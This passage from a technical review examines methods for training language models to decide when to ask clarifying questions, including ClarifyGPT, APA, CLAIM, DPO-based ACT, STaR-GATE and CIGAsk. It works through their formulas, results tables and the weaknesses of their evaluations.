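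Given the list 1, 2, 3 and the number 4, some programs written for the request "increment a list by a number" might return 5, 6, 7 and others 1, 2, 3, 4. The check would detect the ambiguity, and the two outputs suggest asking whether to add the number to each element or append it to the list.

Bugs also make outputs differ. If each of ten programs has a 5% chance of an independent bug that affects the tests, at least one will have such a bug 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if the request is clear. Randomly changing the test inputs can also cause false alarms. One problem that ClarifyGPT handles requires a string with balanced parentheses, and removing part of the string can unbalance it. Programs may then disagree about an input that the user had ruled out.

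The check can also miss the paper's opening example, a request for a function "to sort a list of elements" that doesn't specify ascending or descending order. Most programmers would sort in ascending order, and if the model does so every time, the check won't label the request as ambiguous.

ClarifyGPT uses prompting without fine-tuning. When ten people answered its questions, the share of problems GPT-4 solved on MBPP-sanitized, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. With simulated users, GPT-4's average over four sets rose from 68.0% to 75.8%. These gains are substantial, but they don't measure how well the check detects ambiguity, because a user's reply can also help a model that understood a clear request but wrote a faulty program.

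### Turning the model's uncertainty into training labels

Kim and colleagues use the model's uncertainty to choose its training data, in a four-stage method called Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA).

First, the model answers the 10,036 training questions in AmbigQA, 5,287 of which annotators labelled clear. The questions it handles correctly form one group. In practice, these are the clear questions it answered correctly, because the untrained model never asks for clarification. The rest go to the second stage.

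There, the model rewrites each question to be more specific, or repeats it if it is already clear. The prompt contains one example of each. The question of when the Frozen ride opened at Epcot stays the same, and a question about the legal age of marriage in the USA becomes one about each state. Kim and colleagues then compare how predictable the two versions are. Before each token i, the model has a probability p(v) for every token v in its vocabulary, and the average entropy of a question x with N tokens is

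Hᵢ = −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

H(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ Hᵢ

The information gain is the drop in average entropy from the question x to its rewrite x′:

InfoGain = H(x) − H(x′)

If it exceeds 0.1, the question counts as ambiguous, whatever the annotators said. Here is a calculation with invented entropies, treating each word as one token:

| Word to predict | Entropy, original question | Entropy, rewritten question |
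|---|---|---|
| When | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| did | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| the | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| American | – | 6.5 |
| revolution | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| begin | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The gain is 0.2, so the question counts as ambiguous. A model without the relevant knowledge should gain less from its own rewrite. In one real example, the model added "in the 1960s" to the question "Who sings don't mess around with jim?", but the song dates from 1972. The gain was too small, so the question counted as clear, although the annotators had labelled it ambiguous.

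The third stage supplies the target responses. One version of APA picks at random from three fixed replies, such as "Your question is ambiguous. Can you clarify your question?" In the other, the model compares the question with its rewrite and writes a question about the detail the rewrite added. For "How many pages in a brave new world?", it produced "Which edition of the book are you interested in?" The clarifying question can miss that detail even when the rewrite is sensible. After adding "in the usa" to a question about where *The Old Man and the Sea* was published, the model asked which book the title referred to.

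The last stage is supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of questions the model answered correctly and questions whose gain exceeds the threshold. If there are more of the second kind, only those with the highest gain are kept. Llama 2 7B had 3,088 examples, 1,544 of each kind. The number is the same with a threshold of 0.3, so the number of correct answers must have set the limit. The real cutoff for this model was therefore above 0.3, and the published threshold of 0.1 had no effect.

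### Predictable wording is not the same as clear meaning

APA's formula measures how predictable the wording of a question is, which can change for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. It doesn't use an answer or a set of possible readings. In the invented example, total entropy rises from 18.5 to 21 after the rewrite, but the average falls because the rewrite is longer and the later words are easier to predict.

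More generally, adding k tokens with an average entropy of h to the end of a question with N tokens and an average of H gives a gain of

k(H − h) / (N + k)

The gain is positive whenever the added tokens are more predictable than the existing ones. Adding three tokens with an average entropy of 1.0 to the five-word question above would give a gain of 1.0, ten times the threshold, even if they did not help identify which revolution the user meant.

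The *Brave New World* question counted as ambiguous although the annotators had labelled it clear. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model associated the title with films, songs and other editions, but predictable wording in the model's rewrite would explain the result equally well. The rewrite repaired the grammar and added "1932 novel" and "by aldous huxley", where the word after "aldous" is almost certain.

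Length can't be the whole explanation, because the model expanded a question about the winner of "bigg boss season 5 kannada" into a much longer one about an Indian reality television series, and the original question still counted as clear. A question that the model repeats word for word always has a gain of zero, so some of the sorting depends on whether the model adds anything. Kim and colleagues report no control for length. A simple control would compare each rewrite with another of the same length that adds no relevant fact, such as "Could you please tell me when the revolution began?"

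They do show that the gain is useful for choosing training examples. Keeping the clear half of Llama 2 7B's data fixed, they changed how they selected the ambiguous half. The scores are F1 for detecting ambiguity, which combines the share of ambiguous questions that the model asks about with the share of its clarifying questions that are warranted:

| How the ambiguous half was chosen | SituatedQA-Geo | SituatedQA-Temp | AmbigTriviaQA | AmbigFreebaseQA |
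|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ambiguous, lowest gain | 35.0 | 36.0 | 70.3 | 79.2 |
| Labelled ambiguous, at random | 39.3 | 38.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Labelled ambiguous, highest gain | 41.0 | 39.3 | 74.0 | 82.2 |
| Any label, highest gain (APA) | 43.1 | 41.9 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Choosing by gain instead of at random adds only one or two points. Ignoring the human labels adds another two or three, which is surprising because the tests use human labels. On some of the four sets, these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but the methods rank in the same order on all of them.

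The improvement might mean that perceived ambiguity is the better label. But the model had wrongly answered every question that APA relabels as ambiguous, so the model may partly be learning to ask when it doesn't know the answer.

### How well APA-trained models detect ambiguity

Two of the five test sets, SituatedQA-Geo and SituatedQA-Temp, contain questions whose answers depend on place and time, respectively. The other three were made by rewriting clear questions with help from GPT-4o. None of the five comes from AmbigQA. The table gives F1 for detecting ambiguity for the version of APA with generated questions, averaged over three training runs. The "always ask" column is calculated from the share of ambiguous questions in each set.

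| Test set | Ambiguous (%) | Always ask | Llama 2 7B, full training set | Llama 2 7B, APA | Mistral 7B, full training set | Mistral 7B, APA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SituatedQA-Geo | 20 | 33.8 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 41.3 | 42.1 |
| SituatedQA-Temp | 24 | 38.5 | 36.9 | 41.9 | 33.7 | 40.7 |
| AmbigTriviaQA | 50 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 82.1 |
| AmbigWebQuestions | 50 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
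| AmbigFreebaseQA | 50 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 89.2 |

APA beats training on all 10,036 questions on every test set, using 3,088 examples for Llama 2 and 1,382 for Mistral. The choice of ambiguous questions explains only part of this. The model could already answer all of APA's clear questions, while the full training set also trains it on thousands of facts it didn't know. In the earlier comparison, Llama 2 did slightly better on AmbigTriviaQA when trained on APA's clear questions and randomly chosen ambiguous ones (72.1) than on the full training set (71.3).

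A simpler way to select ambiguous questions also comes close to APA's results. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the same number of examples, choosing the questions labelled ambiguous for which the model's answers had the highest entropy. The trained model scored 75.0 on AmbigTriviaQA and 83.9 on AmbigFreebaseQA, within about a point of APA, but seven points below it on SituatedQA-Temp.

Scores are much higher on the synthesized sets, but so is the score for always asking. Kim and colleagues also tested an untrained Llama 2 7B with the repetition measure, treating low agreement as ambiguity. It scored 34.4 and 38.4 on the two SituatedQA sets, almost exactly the same as always asking, and between 69.2 and 78.7 on the synthesized sets. It almost certainly answered few of the SituatedQA questions, since its F1 for answering clear questions there was below 9.

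The mix of ambiguous and clear questions can account for the whole gap on SituatedQA-Geo but not on AmbigFreebaseQA. If the Llama 2 model trained with APA asked about every ambiguous question in AmbigTriviaQA, it must also have asked about roughly 64% of the clear ones to score 75.7. At those rates, it would score 44 on the mix in SituatedQA-Geo, close to its actual 43.1. The same calculation gives 59 for AmbigFreebaseQA, and assuming any lower rate of asking about ambiguous questions would raise that prediction. The questions in AmbigFreebaseQA must therefore be easier to classify for some other reason, perhaps because of how GPT-4o rewrote them. SituatedQA-Geo isn't entirely natural either, since its makers produced many of its questions by removing a place name, as Cole and colleagues note.

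To check for over-asking, Kim and colleagues took the clear questions that each model had answered correctly before training and counted how many got a clarifying question after training. APA had the lowest rate of all the trained methods in every comparison. This is probably the strongest evidence for APA, although the measure leaves out clear questions that the model got wrong before training.

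A needless clarifying question can even improve the score for answering clear questions if it replaces a wrong answer. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so it rises when the model gives one fewer wrong answer, while recall stays the same. APA usually improves this score, but on SituatedQA-Geo, Mistral scored 39.6 with APA and 47.3 with the simpler selection by answer entropy.

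The scores also don't measure the quality of the clarifying questions. A response counts as a clarifying question if it contains a phrase such as "ambiguous", "not sure" or "clarify", so "I'm not sure" would pass. The fixed replies score better than the generated ones in most of the Mistral results, but a user who reads "Can you clarify your question?" still has to guess what was unclear.

### Disagreement between different models

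Sampling one model repeatedly can't reveal a reading that the model never produces. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) instead collects one answer from each of five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. An entropy above 0.45 suggests that the question needs clarification. If four answers agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50, so a single different answer is enough to pass the threshold.

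They compared this with repeated sampling from one model on three test sets:

| Test set | Needs clarification, according to its labels (%) | Flagged by repeated sampling from one model (%) | Flagged by five models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 62 | 54 | 78 |
| IN3 | 88 | 34 | 73 |
| CLAMBER | 50 | 31 | 61 |

A single model flags too few requests on every set, and far too few on IN3, a set of vague instructions for agents. Five models together flag more, sometimes too many. These totals don't show whether either method flags the right requests. Models can also disagree because some are wrong.

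Yang and colleagues therefore add a second label from a reasoning model, which judges whether the request is missing essential information. If the two labels conflict, another model decides the final label, which happened for 52% of the 10,000 training requests. Two coin flips would disagree about as often, so the entropy and the reasoning model seem to measure quite different things.

CLAIM also uses entropy to choose what to ask. For each request that needs clarification, a model writes three candidate questions with simulated replies, and the five models answer again after each reply. CLAIM selects the question that reduces the entropy most. If the answers were first split 3–1–1 and then all agreed, the entropy would fall from 0.95 to zero. Labelling one request and choosing its question takes up to 25 model calls, but only while building the training set.

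Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these data, followed by reinforcement learning that favours responses scoring above the average of several attempts at the same request. The accuracies below are for deciding whether to ask:

| Training | ClariLM-test (%) | IN3 (%) | CLAMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 78.7 | 54.9 |
| Fine-tuning, labels from entropy only | 74.6 | 79.6 | 48.6 |
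| Fine-tuning, labels from the reasoning model only | 73.4 | 76.9 | 51.4 |
| Fine-tuning, combined labels | 79.6 | 85.2 | 62.0 |
| Combined labels and reinforcement learning (CLAIM) | 81.9 | 87.0 | 65.2 |

The combined labels work best on all three sets. On CLAMBER, where half of the questions are ambiguous, the model did no better than chance with entropy labels alone. IN3 has only 108 requests, and CLAIM got 94 of them right, one fewer than a model that always asks, which would score 88.0%.

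Choosing the question by entropy seems to have a clearer benefit. On ClariLM-test, it raised the share of clarifying questions about the right thing from 43% to 55%, as rated by a judge model.

The five models that supply CLAIM's entropy are all larger than the one it trains, Llama 3.1 8B. They may be able to identify both a golf and a tennis championship when Llama 3.1 8B can identify only one, so the label could be wrong for that model in the same way as a human label.

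## Training on preferences between asking and answering

A preference pair shows the model both a response to give and one to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning shows only the first. The pair ranks a clarifying question above a confident answer when the request is ambiguous, and an answer above a needless question when the request is clear.

Training on the clarifying question alone makes direct answers less likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. But every token of the question counts in the loss, so much of the training goes into its exact wording, which hardly matters. A preference pair can also rank one clarifying question above another, which helps if the model already asks but asks about the wrong thing.

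### The DPO loss

The usual method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. For one pair, the loss L depends on a margin m:

m = β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

L = −log σ(m)

Here x is the request plus any earlier conversation or documents, y⁺ is the better response, and y⁻ is the worse one. π(y|x) is the probability the model in training assigns to the whole response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. The constant β controls how far the model has to move from that copy to reach a given margin. The logistic function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

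Suppose the request is ambiguous, y⁺ is a clarifying question and y⁻ is a guess. After some training, the question is about 7.4 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of +2) and the guess is about 0.37 times as likely (a log-ratio of −1). With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is about 0.55. It was 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were zero, and it would be 0.85 if the margin were −0.3.

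*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this loss from a formula for the model that maximizes a given reward minus a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. In that formula, the reward for a response is β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the request and cancels out within a pair. The 0.574 in the example is therefore the model's implied probability that a rater would prefer the question. DPO pushes on each pair in proportion to one minus this probability, so it pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

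The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −1 for the question and −4 for the answer give the same loss as +2 and −1. In the first case, both have become less likely, so some other response must have become more likely, possibly a refusal or a different guess.

A pair also records which response is better but not by how much. It keeps only the sign of (1 − p) × E − Q from the rule for when to ask, so texting the wrong person and listing the wrong team's players can produce the same training signal. Reward-aware preference optimization, a variant used for tool calls, also uses the size of the difference.

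### Switching the action and playing out the conversation

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify*, designed action-based contrastive self-training (ACT) for tasks with few example conversations. Every assistant turn in those conversations either asks for clarification or answers. The method works as follows:

1. Take an assistant turn from a conversation as the winning response, and note whether it asks or answers.
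2. Switch the action. A large model (Gemini Ultra) writes a losing response that answers where the original asked, or asks where it answered.
3. During training, sample a new response from the current version of the model.
4. Use a prompted language model to classify the new response as a question or an answer. If it is the wrong action, it replaces the losing response in the pair.
5. If it is the right action, play out the conversation. A simulated user with a summary of the original user's goal replies to each question until the model answers.
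6. Compare the final answer with the known correct one. If it is good enough, the whole exchange replaces the winning response. Otherwise, it replaces the losing response.
7. Update the model with the DPO loss on the revised pair, and repeat.

In one example, a user asks a database assistant to "Show me information about airports related to the Robinson R-22 aircraft." The model asks what the user is looking for, and the simulated user replies that they want an average number of passengers. If the model then writes a query for the maximum, the exchange becomes the losing response, while the original clarifying question remains the winning one. Both responses now begin with a question, so the pair teaches the model how to ask and how to use the reply. If the model guesses the right query without asking, step 4 still makes that query the losing response, because that step checks only whether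 the model asked or answered.

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B, on 50, 100 or 250 conversations from each of three datasets. They compared ACT with SFT on the same conversations, and on two of the datasets with iterative reasoning preference optimization (IRPO), which also builds pairs from the model's own responses but ignores the distinction between asking and answering. The first dataset, PACIFIC, has questions about financial tables and text:

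| Training | Conversations | When to ask (macro F1) | Final answers (F1) | Final answers after a question (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50 | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| IRPO | 50 | 67.7 | 56.7 | 34.4 |
| ACT | 50 | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| SFT | 100 | 82.3 | 60.3 | 49.9 |
| IRPO | 100 | 84.5 | 55.2 | 38.2 |
| ACT | 100 | 86.0 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| SFT | 250 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| IRPO | 250 | 85.4 | 58.4 | 40.3 |
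| ACT | 250 | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 for asking and the F1 for answering with equal weight. About 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*), so a model that never asks would score about 46.

ACT has the best scores at every training set size, but its lead over SFT in deciding when to ask shrinks from 13 points with 50 conversations to under 3 with 250. Its final answers are only 0.6 to 2.4 points better. Chen and Sun (2025), in a Google Research post also titled *Learning to clarify*, highlight a relative improvement of 35.7% in final answers, but that figure compares ACT on one model with SFT on another, Gemini Pro. When both methods use the same model and the same 50 conversations, ACT raises the score from 61.3 to 61.9, or 1%.

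Chen and colleagues also removed parts of ACT to measure what each contributes, again with 50 PACIFIC conversations:

| Version | When to ask (macro F1) | Final answers (F1) | Final answers after a question (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, for comparison | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| ACT with randomly chosen actions in the pairs | 63.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| Fixed pairs with the action switched | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
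| The same, plus the model's own responses | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| The same, plus simulated conversations (full ACT) | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

Training on fixed preference pairs improved the model's decisions about when to ask, but its answers were slightly worse than after SFT. Sampling the model's own responses improved the decisions by another 6.6 points. Playing out the conversation hardly affected the decisions, but it improved the answers that followed a question by 7.1 points.

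Preference pairs that don't contrast asking with answering worked less well. In the first version of their paper, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a common method in which the preferred response comes from a stronger model. With 50 training conversations, this method scored 59.4 on deciding when to ask, well below SFT. With 250, it scored 87.7 and had caught up with SFT.

### Near-perfect on one dataset, rarely asking on another

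The researchers made the second dataset, AmbigSQL, by ambiguity injection. Gemini Ultra rewrote clear database requests to obscure what information the user wanted, which records the request was about or how to present the results. For example, "How many singers do we have?" became "Tell me about the singers." The training set has 7,000 clear requests and 7,000 ambiguous ones. Gemini Ultra wrote correct queries for 31.2% of the ambiguous requests without asking for clarification, and for 77.0% when it also had the clarifying exchange. Most of the rewrites therefore removed useful information, though some of the requests it got right without asking may have needed little clarification.

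After training on 250 conversations, ACT chose the right action for 99.9% of AmbigSQL requests, and SFT did so for 99.8%. ACT's advantage was in writing correct queries after training on very little data. With 50 conversations, 43.6% of its final queries were correct, compared with 21.9% for SFT. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with ten examples, chose the right action only 72.1% of the time but got 63.5% of the queries right, compared with 52.3% for ACT trained on 250 conversations.

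The results look very different on Abg-CoQA, which has questions about passages of text. With 250 conversations, ACT's macro F1 for when to ask was 53.3, while a model that never asks would score about 47. The first version of the paper also gives ACT's accuracy (86.2%) and an average F1 weighted by the number of ambiguous and clear questions (83.3). Together, these figures imply that about 12% of the questions were ambiguous and that ACT asked for clarification on only about one in ten of those. Never asking would have been right about 88% of the time, slightly more often than ACT. ACT's final answers were still closer to the correct ones than SFT's (75.1 against 66.2 on a similarity score), so it seems to have learned to answer better rather than to recognize ambiguity.

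The different shares of ambiguous requests in the two datasets probably explain part of this gap. A random 250 examples from AmbigSQL would include about 125 ambiguous requests, while 250 examples at Abg-CoQA's rate would include about 30. The score of 99.8% after so little ordinary fine-tuning also suggests that Gemini's rewrites are easy to recognize.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

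ACT takes its winning action from an existing conversation. Developers more often ask raters to compare responses, and in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this causes much of the guessing. A rater usually reads the conversation so far and ranks candidates for the next turn. Suppose the user asked, "Who is the highest paid football player?" One candidate names Cristiano Ronaldo, and the other asks whether the user means soccer or American football. A rater thinking of soccer sees a complete answer in the first and no information in the second. A rater thinking of American football might prefer the question, but many datasets keep only the majority's choice.

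Zhang and colleagues instead compare responses after the user has replied and the model has answered. Their method needs a set of k correct answers for each question, one for each way people understood it. For each of those answers, a simulated user who expects it replies to the clarifying question, and the model then gives a final answer. The score of a clarifying question is the share of simulated users who get the answer they expected:

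score = (1/k) Σᵢ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the final answer ŷᵢ matches the expected answer yᵢ, and 0 otherwise. A direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user receives the same ŷ. If asking and answering directly score equally, the direct answer is preferred.

If one user is a soccer fan and the other is a fan of American football, the direct answer "Cristiano Ronaldo" scores 0.5 because it is right for only one of them. The clarifying question scores 1 if the model then answers both users correctly, so it is labeled as the preferred response. If the model knows only the soccer answer, the question also scores 0.5, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie. The label therefore depends on whether the model can answer correctly once the user has replied.

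The researchers fine-tuned three models on 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then applied DPO with β = 0.1, using questions from a separate set of about 64,600. A fine-tuned model simulated the user during training and GPT-4 did so in the evaluation, which reduces the risk that the models merely adapted to one simulator. The table shows F1 on AmbigQA, which compares the answers that the users received with the correct ones:

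| Method | Share of questions on which it asks (%) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer, SFT | 0 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, SFT | 100 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, DPO with single-turn scores | 100 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, DPO with simulated turns | 100 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Ask or answer, SFT | 12, 40, 43 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
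| Ask or answer, DPO with simulated turns | 56, 57, 61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Among the models that always ask, training on preferences from simulated turns beat training on preferences from single-turn scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points. This is good evidence that looking ahead helps identify useful questions. The comparison doesn't test whether single-turn raters prefer a guess to a clarifying question, because the single-turn scores were used only to rank clarifying questions against one another. The scores also came from Starling, a reward model trained on AI feedback rather than human ratings.

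The models that always ask also improved on clear questions. Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3 on clear questions and from 16.8 to 28.2 on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. The scores might also have risen because the simulated user knows the correct answer. The researchers rejected replies that contained it, but a reply such as "the one from the 1990s" could still rule out most of the wrong answers. A real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't always give such hints.

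These results also depend on a second model that specializes in answering after a clarification. When the researchers merged it with the model that asks, Llama 2's score fell from 32.8 to 28.7, which was still above the single-turn result.

### Choosing when to ask

The last two rows of the table show models that could ask or answer. DPO raised Llama 2's ask rate from 12% to 56% and its F1 by 3 points. Most of that gain could come from asking more often. To check, Zhang and colleagues had the same model ask for clarification on a randomly chosen 56% of the questions. Its F1 was 23.4, compared with 24.3 when it chose which questions to ask about, so its choices added less than a point.

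The researchers also measured how often the model correctly decided whether to answer directly, which it should do only if the question is clear and its direct answer is right. Llama 2 made the correct decision 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for choosing at random with the same ask rate. This shows some ability to choose, but the score is well below the roughly 90% that a model would get by always asking. Always asking scores so high because only about 40% of the test questions were clear, and Llama 2 could answer roughly a quarter of those correctly.

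Llama 2's choices agreed with human labels hardly more often than random choices did (53.7% against 52.1%). Always asking would have been right for 59.8% of the questions, because 1,172 of the 1,960 were ambiguous. A separate classifier trained to predict which questions needed clarification reached 59.0%, but its F1 for the final answers was slightly lower, at 23.9. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a strength of their method, since it can avoid asking about ambiguous questions when the model couldn't use the reply. But, like labels based on perceived ambiguity, this can lead a model to ask fewer questions about subjects it knows less about.

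### Who decides how much asking is enough

A preference label reflects a judgement about how valuable a question is. Zhang and colleagues' labels penalize a question only when it ties with an answer. They also count each distinct answer as one user, so an interpretation that hardly anyone intends counts as much as the usual one.

Suppose 95% of users mean one thing and 5% another, and the model knows both answers. A direct answer scores 0.5 under this method and a good clarifying question scores 1, so training favours asking. If the score instead weighted each reading by how common it is and subtracted 0.1 for a question, the direct answer would score 0.95 and the question 0.9. The earlier rule for when to ask also favours answering directly in this case.

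Any fixed penalty for asking will still be wrong for some users. Li, Wu and Meng cite a 2025 method by Berant and colleagues that lets developers adjust the penalty through a cost coefficient instead of building it into the labels. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) argues that the need for clarification also varies by user, because a request that is ambiguous to one may be clear to another.

In ACT, whoever wrote the original conversation determines whether asking or answering counts as the better action. Chen and colleagues call their assumption that these labels are objective one of the work's biggest limitations. They also trained ACT without human action labels, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify PACIFIC's assistant turns as questions or answers. Its labels matched the human ones 98.5% of the time, and ACT's macro F1 with 50 conversations fell only from 82.2 to 80.1. But Gemini only had to recognize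 whether an existing turn was a question, so the decision to ask still came from the original conversation.

People don't necessarily ask for clarification when wording is ambiguous. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person tells another how to build something out of blocks, and found no strong correlation between ambiguous wording and clarifying questions. The builders typically asked about the task itself, such as which way a block should face when the instructions gave only its colour and the number needed. A model trained to ask when people asked may therefore learn to notice missing task details more than ambiguous language. That is probably the more useful skill for most assistants, but the model would score poorly on a test of linguistic ambiguity.

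*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) counts a question as worthwhile only if the reply would reduce the number of remaining candidates, a criterion that depends less on a rater's taste. It applies this criterion to a test built from SIMMC 2.1, a set of shopping dialogues in which a request such as "the jacket" can refer to several objects. The criterion works because the test has a known list of candidates, which an ordinary chat request doesn't have.

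A model's ask rate on ambiguous requests is not enough to show that it has learned when to ask, whatever the criterion. *CLEAT* (2026) compares several methods on IN3 and finds that some have similar ask rates on vague instructions but differ substantially in how often they correctly decide whether to ask across vague and clear instructions combined.

### Pairs that no longer match the model

Preference pairs made before training can also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues sampled all their candidate responses before DPO began, and the direct answers came from a different fine-tuned model than the one they were training to choose between asking and answering. At the start, Llama 2 asked for clarification on about 12% of questions, so its typical error was presumably a guess. By the end it asked on about 56%, and needless clarifying questions must have become much more common. The losing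 responses in a fixed dataset don't change to reflect this.

The best evidence for sampling from the current model is the ACT experiment, where it raised macro F1 from 74.8 to 81.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that losing responses written by another model may be too unlike anything the trained model would produce. Lowering the probability of an already very unlikely response has little effect on the model's behavior.

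ACT samples from the current model and updates its pairs, but the preferred action in each pair stays fixed, so Li, Wu and Meng are only partly right to describe it as offline and unable to adapt as the model changes. Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning, and they report an F1 of 79.5 on PACIFIC, compared with 68.1 for ACT. They caution against a direct comparison because the base models and evaluation protocols differ. The amount of data also differs, since ACT used 250 conversations and CIGAsk drew on a training set of about 15,000 examples. The 68.1 is ACT's score for its immediate response, and its score for final answers was 65.7.

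## Rewarding useful questions with a simulated user

A preference pair records someone's decision about whether asking or answering is better. A different approach lets the model hold many conversations with a simulated user and rewards the ones that turn out well. The simulated user has the full request in its prompt. The trained model has only the incomplete request, so it must either ask for the missing fact or guess it. The reward depends on how well its final answer matches what the full request called for. (ACT also plays out conversations, but turns the results into preference pairs.)

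### Fine-tuning on the model's best conversations

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) stayed close to supervised training. Mistral 7B generated the questions, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B simulated the user, following one of 110 short biographies written by GPT-4. The requests were for everyday things, such as a good book to read. GPT-4 also wrote an ideal response for each of the 25,500 pairings of a biography and a request.

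Mistral held ten conversations for each training pairing, with up to three questions in each. The researchers scored each conversation by the probability that the original Mistral gave the ideal response after it. They fine-tuned the original model on the questions from the highest-scoring conversation of the ten, then repeated the process with the new model.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Better questions explain only part of this. When the original model wrote its responses from the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and fell back to 50% in the third round. The trained model had also learned to use the replies, because the researchers included its own final responses in the training data. Without those responses, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When the researchers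 trained it on GPT-4's ideal responses instead, the win rate fell and then settled at about 50%, which Andukuri and colleagues attribute to the model making up facts about the user. GPT-4 had read the biography, so its responses contained details that the conversation hadn't revealed.

The method cannot teach a model when to ask, because the researchers set the number of questions in advance. It also rewards questions about details of doubtful value. One ideal response advises an astrophysicist to prepare for unexpected interview questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A question that uncovers the letters scores well because it makes this response more probable, although the letters have nothing to do with getting a job. Because the score applies to a whole conversation, training also reinforces a useless question if the others were good.

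### Separate rewards for what to ask and when

CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, scores each question separately. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each request, the model holds five conversations with GPT-4o as the simulated user and may ask up to three questions in each. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the five conversations from each conversation's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the five rewards. It then makes the tokens of above-average conversations more likely and those of below-average conversations less likely.

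The outcome reward is the word overlap (F1) between the final answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. A second reward, the information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped:

IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without the reply)

Here y* is the correct answer and P is its probability according to a reference model that training doesn't change. In one example, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The trained model asks which period the user means, and the user replies that it is the one ending in December 2019. If this raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.10 to 0.40, the gain is ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and with a weight of 0.3 the reward is about 0.42. When a prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user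 only restated the request, so that question would earn little or no reward.

Because the gain depends on a ratio, raising the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.004 earns the same 0.42, even though the answer remains very unlikely. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats before applying the weight. They then rescale the gains within each group to average zero, so a question gets credit only for being more informative than the other questions about the same request. The rescaled gains therefore teach the model to choose better questions but give it little incentive to ask one.

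That reason comes mainly from a bonus with four cases, which requires a label saying whether the request is ambiguous:

| Request | Model's action | Bonus | Bonus plus outcome reward for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks | +0.3 | 1.3 |
| Ambiguous | Answers immediately | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Clear | Asks | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Clear | Answers immediately | 0 | 1.0 |

GRPO compares conversations about the same request, so only the differences in their rewards matter. Asking earns 0.6 more than answering if the request is ambiguous and 0.3 less if it is clear. If the model estimates the chance of ambiguity as r, the bonus favours asking when 0.6r > 0.3(1 − r), or r > 1/3. Dividing by the standard deviation shifts this threshold somewhat, as does any effect of the question on the answer. Still, a model that maximises the expected bonus could ask up to two unnecessary questions for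 every necessary one.

### Three in five questions are unneeded

The main results are for Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC's financial questions. ReAct is a prompting method that lets the model reason before choosing whether to ask or answer. The last column is calculated from the two ask rates, assuming that 16% of requests are ambiguous.

| Method | Final answers (F1) | Asks when ambiguous (%) | Asks when clear (%) | Unneeded questions (% of those asked) |
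|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct prompt | 48.1 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 87 |
| Supervised start | 58.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Outcome reward only | 68.3 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 68 |
| Outcome and information gain | 73.6 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 53 |
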